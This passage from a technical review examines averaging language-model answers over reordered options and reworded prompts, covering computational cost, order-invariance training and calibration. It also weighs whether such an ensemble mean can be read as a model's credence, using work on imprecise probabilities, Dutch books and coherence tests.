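With K prompts, the saving is (K − 1)/K times the share of the prompt that is identical. This method suits reordered answer options well because the options usually come at the end of the prompt. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) used it in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* to average over option orders with three models of about 3 billion parameters. On four sets of questions, it saved 36% to 55% of the tokens and 84% to 95% of the running time. The time saving is larger probably because they also ran the orders as a batch.

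Using fewer orders can still save more than reusing computation. With a 55% saving from reuse, 24 orders take as many tokens as about 11 ordinary passes, while the four rotations take only four passes without reuse.

Reworded instructions usually come first, which prevents the wordings from sharing computation. Putting a long document or an image before the instructions lets every wording reuse the computation for it. If the instructions are long and the inputs short, as with prompts that contain many solved examples, keeping the instructions first and storing the results for each wording is better, because every later input can reuse them. Either layout may change the model's answers, so it needs testing before use.

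### Extra passes only for close questions

Ok and colleagues found that the gap between the top two options in a single order, which is available after one pass, helps predict whether reordering will change the answer. Khan and colleagues grouped questions by the same gap in the averaged probabilities. Two different orders led to different answers 72% of the time for the smaller model and 70% for the larger when the gap was smallest, compared with 0% and 2% when it was largest.

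This suggests running one order first and adding the other three only if the top two options are close. If 30% of questions need the extra passes, the average is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 passes per question instead of four. Khan and colleagues didn't test this rule.

The rule has a serious weakness for calibration because it would skip confident errors, where averaging reduces NLL most. For Gemma-3-12B on UnsafeBench, adding prompts only when confidence was below 90% would have left nearly all of the median prompt's errors unchanged.

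A strong letter preference can also create a wide gap in every order. Running two orders for every question, and the remaining orders when the two answers differ, can reveal this preference. This takes at least two passes per question, whereas PriDe removes a constant letter preference with little more than one.

Whether to add passes should also depend on the model actually in use. Khan and colleagues gave the 4-bit versions of two models the questions that the 16-bit versions had answered with the widest gaps. The smaller 4-bit model still gave different answers under two orders 51% of the time, and the larger one did so 17% of the time.

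### Training a model to ignore the order

Further training can make a model less sensitive to order, so that one pass is enough. This training requires access to the model's weights, but it only has to be done once.

Guda and colleagues trained a small add-on to each model without using correct answers. The training minimises two quantities:

- The first is the variation in each option's log-probability across different orders.
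- The second is the entropy of the probabilities, which stops the model from becoming consistent by giving every option the same probability.

On average across models and datasets, the training reduced the variance of the probabilities across orders by 58%. It also raised accuracy by 20% relative to the original. An add-on trained on one dataset reduced the variance on the others too.

By the Brier identity, averaging over the orders would improve the Brier score by this variance, so a smaller variance leaves less to gain from averaging. But the single pass may still be less well calibrated than the average was, because the entropy term pushes the model towards confident answers, which could make overconfidence worse. Guda and colleagues' main results cover accuracy and several measures of order effects, but not ECE, NLL or the Brier score.

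Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, used reinforcement learning with correct answers. In ordinary GRPO, a model samples several answers to one prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The modified version works as follows:

1. Show each question in five orders, the four rotations and the reverse of the original, and sample eight answers to each.
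2. Give each answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Add +1 if it matches the most common option among all 40 answers, and −1 if it doesn't or if there is a tie.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the average of all 40, so that success in one favourable order isn't enough.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when it answers without reasoning first. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested all 24 orders. Consistency is the average share of orders that led to a question's most common answer.

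| Benchmark | Original: accuracy | Original: vote over 24 orders | Trained: accuracy | Trained: vote over 24 orders | Consistency, original to trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.3% | 27.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 40.0% to 54.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 73.0% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 82.5% to 89.9% |
| TinyMMLU (exam subjects) | 54.2% | 57.0% | 66.5% | 72.0% | 68.9% to 77.9% |

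On all three benchmarks, one pass through the trained model was more accurate than a vote over 24 passes through the original. Much of this gain came from practice at answering exam questions rather than from the modified method's handling of order. Ordinary GRPO reached 67.3% accuracy on TinyMMLU, compared with 67.9% for the modified version when it reasoned before answering. Consistency was 77.9% for ordinary GRPO and 81.9% for the modified version. Order still affected the trained model's answers, since a vote over 24 orders raised its accuracy on TinyMMLU by another 5.5 points when it answered directly.

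The learned consistency was partly specific to the changes used in training, which altered each option's position and letter together. On PreferenceBench, where the model chooses the better of two responses, consistency was 87.2% when both changed, 62.8% when only the letters changed, and 66.9% when only the positions changed. Neither training method aimed to make a model less sensitive to rewording.

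Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also leave calibration out of their main results, and their reward is a reason to check it. Apart from small terms for length and format, a wrong answer that agrees with the majority gets a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, the same as a correct answer that disagrees with it. Training could therefore make some wrong answers more stable across orders. Averaging would then no longer lower the model's confidence in them, and disagreement between orders would no longer reveal them.

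## Whether the average stands for a belief

The four prompts in the oxygen-and-sugar example gave "photosynthesis" probabilities of 0.80, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.70. It is tempting to conclude that the model is 70% confident, but no prompt produced that number. There are three ways to understand it:

- The model has one degree of belief in the answer, which philosophers call a credence. Each wording distorts it a little, and averaging removes the distortion.
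- The mean is a forecast that the user builds from the model's outputs. It can be useful without describing any state of the model.
- The model has no single credence, and a range such as 0.45 to 0.90 describes its state better than one number.

The Brier score of the mean is the same on all three views, but which view is right matters for judging whether a model is honest about its confidence and for predicting what it will do under a prompt outside the ensemble. For the models in the calibration experiments, it is safest to treat the mean only as a forecast. There is good evidence that more capable models have something like a single credence, but one question measures it nearly as well as many do.

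### One belief behind many wordings

Cox and colleagues argue that averaging recovers what the model really thinks about a question's meaning. They picture the meaning as a circle divided into m equal arcs, one for each wording. If Q(tᵢ) is the model's distribution of answers to wording tᵢ, they take its true distribution for the meaning c to be

Q(c) = (1/m) × [Q(t₁) + Q(t₂) + … + Q(t_m)]

They then model drawing paraphrases as walking around the circle in steps of a fixed irrational length. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, such a walk spends equal time in arcs of equal length in the long run, so the average over paraphrases approaches Q(c) as their number grows.

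The theorem covers only the last step, which ordinary random sampling could also handle. The theorem doesn't show that the average over wordings is the model's true distribution for the meaning. That claim rests on Cox and colleagues' explicit assumption that every wording is equally likely. But there is no natural list of the ways to ask a question. Allowing an optional "please" doubles the list, and a paraphrasing program produces some wordings far more often than others.

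The "belief" depends on how the prompts are weighted. With 70% of the weight on the reworded question and 10% on each of the other three prompts, the mean for "photosynthesis" is 0.82. With 70% on the reordered options, it is 0.55. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 28 models about moral choices and defined a model's probability of choosing an action as a weighted average over question forms. They left the weights to the analyst and warned that other weights can lead to other conclusions. They used equal weights on six forms, made from three templates with the two actions in either order. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also assumes equal weights. Weighting each wording by how often people use it would instead give the average answer that users get. That quantity is clear, but it depends on the users as well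 as the model.

Even if a model had a single credence, the plain mean might differ from it. In the letter-preference example, only the mean of log-probabilities recovered the probability that the options' content supported. Recovering a credence therefore requires knowing how wording distorts it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimate this distortion from data, and their results are the best evidence for a single credence. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact. Three asked how likely it was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. The analysis works as follows:

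1. Assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's credence.
2. For each question, fit a curve that relates z to the model's answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" are α + β × (log-odds of z), where α and β belong to that question.
3. On new cases, infer z from the answers to some questions and use it to predict the answers to the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case gave no detectable improvement. Predictions for less capable models were much worse.

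One number, z, therefore summarises a strong model's answers well, but z isn't the ensemble mean. If a question makes the model answer "yes" too readily, that question's α can correct for the bias, whereas a plain mean keeps it. The weaker models did have such biases, and often needed a higher credence before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a z inferred from all the other answers, so further questions could add little.

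When a model reasons before giving a probability, it is unclear whose credence the average represents. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An average over reasoning runs therefore combines runs that have already reached different views.

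### A forecast that the user builds

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that the usual measurements reveal credences, even if models have them. One rule they consider divides the probability of "Yes" and its synonyms by the total for "Yes", "No" and their synonyms. The safety experiments did much the same with U and S. This method leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence.

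Keeling and Street also object that equivalent wordings give different probabilities, so any choice of a single prompt for reading off the credence is arbitrary. The natural response is to pool answers over several wordings. They reply that pooling would need its own theoretical justification, that is, a reason to think the pooled answers reliably reflect the credence. Pooling is less arbitrary than using a single prompt, but that doesn't show that it reliably recovers the credence.

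An average doesn't have to stand for a belief to be well calibrated, because calibration depends only on how well the numbers match the outcomes. In the safety experiments, the constant guess had a much lower ECE than the ensemble mean, even though it reflects no opinion about any image. The average of ten people's forecasts can likewise be well calibrated even if none of the ten agrees with it.

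Keeling and Street think that most researchers do mean to describe credences, because many of them want models to be honest about their own confidence. Calibration doesn't guarantee that honesty, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street argue that a credence should come from the model and not from the user's settings, so the natural temperature to use is the one from training. Recalibrating with a temperature fitted on labelled examples improves the forecast by adding information about the outcomes, so the result is even less the model's own opinion.

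In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that something inside a model should meet before we call it a belief. Each is a matter of degree. The last column of the table applies them to the ensemble mean.

| Standard | What it requires | Can the ensemble mean meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Being mostly right where the model should know the answer | Yes |
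| Coherence | Staying the same under rephrasing, and fitting together across related claims | Partly |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the belief works across subjects | Partly, since calibration can change with the subject |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | No |

The mean fails the last standard because the user calculates it after all the forward passes, so it can't influence any of them. At best, it measures a belief encoded in the model's activations. To show that it does, one would have to find activations that track the mean, change them and see whether the model's answers change accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who altered activations that seemed to encode truth and checked whether the model got worse at judging statements true or false.

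Consistency under rephrasing also means less for an average than for a single prompt. Getting the same probability from a model under every wording is evidence about the model, but an average varies less simply because it is an average. Averaging does not change the model, unlike training it to ignore the order of the options. A steadier answer can still be wrong, as Ok and colleagues found when combining answers from different option orders settled some questions on a wrong option.

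*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) measured consistency in models with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models gave the same answer to two versions of a question 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. Hase and colleagues also tested logical consistency. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate, but the models followed this kind of rule only 16.5% of the time. Averaging over wordings wouldn't fix this logical inconsistency, because it treats each statement separately.

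On the first dataset, consistency was also higher when the model answered the original question correctly (91.8%) than when it didn't (61.4%). An average is therefore more likely to reflect a settled answer when the model is right than when it is wrong, which is when its confidence most needs correcting.

### A range instead of a number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a long-standing alternative to the single credence, in which a set of probability functions represents a person's belief, like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The entry also explains the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between having a precise credence that questioning reveals only roughly and having no precise credence at all. Averaging several rough measurements makes sense in the first case, but in the second there is no precise credence for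 the average to approach, and more measurements only show the spread more fully.

Suppose two prompts give one claim probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and another two prompts both give a second claim 0.5.

| | First claim (0.95 and 0.05) | Second claim (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Range | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Confidence that a user sees after asking once | 0.95 | 0.50 |
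| Chance that two samples from one prompt agree | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Average Brier score of a single prompt | 0.4525 | 0.25 |

A user who asks once and acts at 90% confidence will always act on the first claim and never on the second. On the first claim, one of the two prompts will lead to the wrong action, and asking again with the same prompt will usually give the same answer, which is falsely reassuring. The mean is a sensible forecast for someone who has run both prompts, but it doesn't describe what happens to people who use only one. Scherrer and colleagues call models that behave as in the first column hard to interpret, because they appear to have specific beliefs that depend on the form of the question.

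A range can also help decide when to answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains several small add-ons to one model, which together produce a set of probability distributions. The system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set favours another. For a prompt ensemble and a question with two options, this means answering only when every prompt favours the same option. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95 for one option would lead to an answer, but 0.45, 0.85 and 0.95 wouldn't, although the mean is 0.75 in both cases.

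In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) gives a philosophical argument for ranges, which is that rational credence shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in how a situation is presented, and imprecise credences satisfy this demand better than precise ones. But a range taken from a prompt ensemble still depends on the choice of prompts, in some ways more than the mean does. A single odd prompt can stretch the range to nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1. Adding prompts from the same source stabilizes the mean, while the range can only stay the same or grow. Anyone who needs to calculate an expected loss also still has to choose a number from the range.

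New evidence can also widen a range, a problem known as dilation. Suppose every member of the committee gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads, and their probabilities for some unrelated claim run from 0.1 to 0.9. They then learn that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Each member's probability of heads now equals its probability for the claim, so the range for heads has widened from 0.5 alone to 0.1 through 0.9. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether a different updating rule or a limit on which sets of probabilities are permitted could avoid this.

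### Related claims and new evidence

Credences in related claims should be consistent. If they aren't, someone can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair at the stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.45. Someone betting at these probabilities would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false, and would lose $0.20 either way.

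Averaging removes this kind of error only if it goes in different directions under different prompts.

| | Claim | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

If the second prompt's probabilities had added up to 0.80, the means would have added up to 1. But if a model tends to agree with any statement, its probabilities will add up to more than 1 under every wording, and so will their means. The user can force the sum to 1 by averaging 0.75 with 1 − 0.45, which gives 0.65 for the claim. This makes the forecast coherent, but the model's own answers are still incoherent.

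Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence in 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. They asked about 14 overlapping events for each stock, each in a separate session. In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. They scored incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, which was about 0.011 in this case. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

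Andrews and Sarkar show that their score equals the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest single difference. Any average of coherent forecasts is coherent, so the distance for the ensemble mean is at most the average distance for the prompts. As with the Brier score, averaging has this guarantee but does not remove errors that all the prompts share.

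Averaging can create incoherence over time even when the probabilities from each prompt are coherent. Conditioning on evidence E, such as a positive medical test, means replacing the probability of a claim H, such as that the patient is ill, with P(H and E) / P(E).

| | P(E) | P(H given E) | P(H and E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

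Conditioning each prompt's probabilities on the positive test and then averaging gives 0.50. Averaging first and then conditioning gives 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82, because it puts more weight on the prompt under which a positive test was more likely. If the model updates correctly under each prompt, a user who adds the test result to every prompt and averages the new answers gets 0.50.

A bookmaker can exploit someone who always bets at the ensemble's means:

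1. Before the test, the bookmaker sells this person a ticket that pays 1 if the test is positive and the patient is ill. The price is 0.41.
2. The bookmaker also buys from the same person a ticket that pays 0.50 if the test is positive. The price is 0.25.
3. If the test is positive, the bookmaker collects 0.50 on the second ticket and buys back the first one at its new price of 0.50.

The bookmaker gains 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 whether the test is positive or negative. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of initial wealth that someone can be guaranteed to lose in this way. This share is D / (1 + D), where D measures how far the current probabilities are from those expected after updating. In this example D is 0.16, so the share is about 14%. The paper notes that such a loss doesn't show that either set of probabilities is inaccurate.

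Averaging the log-probabilities of all the combined outcomes avoids this problem, and gives 0.50 in the example whether one averages or conditions first. But its probability for "A or B" can depend on whether the prompts treat A and B as one option or two, so neither kind of average behaves like a single credence in every respect.

### Tests for a belief

If the mean measures a belief, it shouldn't matter who writes the prompts. To test this, two people could write separate prompt pools for the same questions and compare the means. Splitting one person's pool at random is a much weaker test, because the two halves will agree more closely as the pool grows whether or not the model believes anything. If the standard deviation across prompts is 0.25 and each half has 15 prompts, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.09. If separately written pools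 of that size differ by much more than this, the mean depends on who wrote the prompts.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats credence as hidden and examines whether any coherent credences could explain the confidence a model shows. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, turn this kind of question into checks that don't require knowing the correct answers. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, and the probabilities of a complete set of exclusive outcomes should add up to 1. A narrower event should never get a higher probability than a wider one that includes it. For instance, a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95% than at least 90%. Filbry and colleagues ask the questions both in one conversation and in separate ones, where the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.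 One could run the same checks on ensemble means.

Passing coherence tests wouldn't be enough, because absurd opinions can be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

Another test is whether the ensemble mean predicts what the model does. Smolin and Wilder put the same decision to a model in three ways. One version told it to act if the probability was above one third, another said that a missed case cost twice as much as a false alarm, and the third described acting as a bet that would win two points or lose one. A model that has a single credence, follows instructions and is neutral about risk should act in the same cases under all three. The mean would pass the test if it predicted these decisions, under prompts outside the ensemble, better than the probability from a single prompt does. If it predicts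 only the outcomes better, it is a good forecast but not a better measure of belief.

A final test is to add evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) argues that two beliefs can give the same answer now but respond differently to new information. Suppose two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then one sees 32 heads in 64 tosses and the other sees no tosses. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, but if the next toss is heads, the first moves to 0.507 and the second to 0.667. In tests of nine models, the strength of a belief depended less on the amount of evidence than on its form and on the question used to measure the belief.

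Two prompt pools that agree at first should therefore still agree after the same evidence is added to every prompt. The result may depend on the model's tools. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating, but did far better when they could reason and run code. The test should therefore give the model the tools it will have in use.
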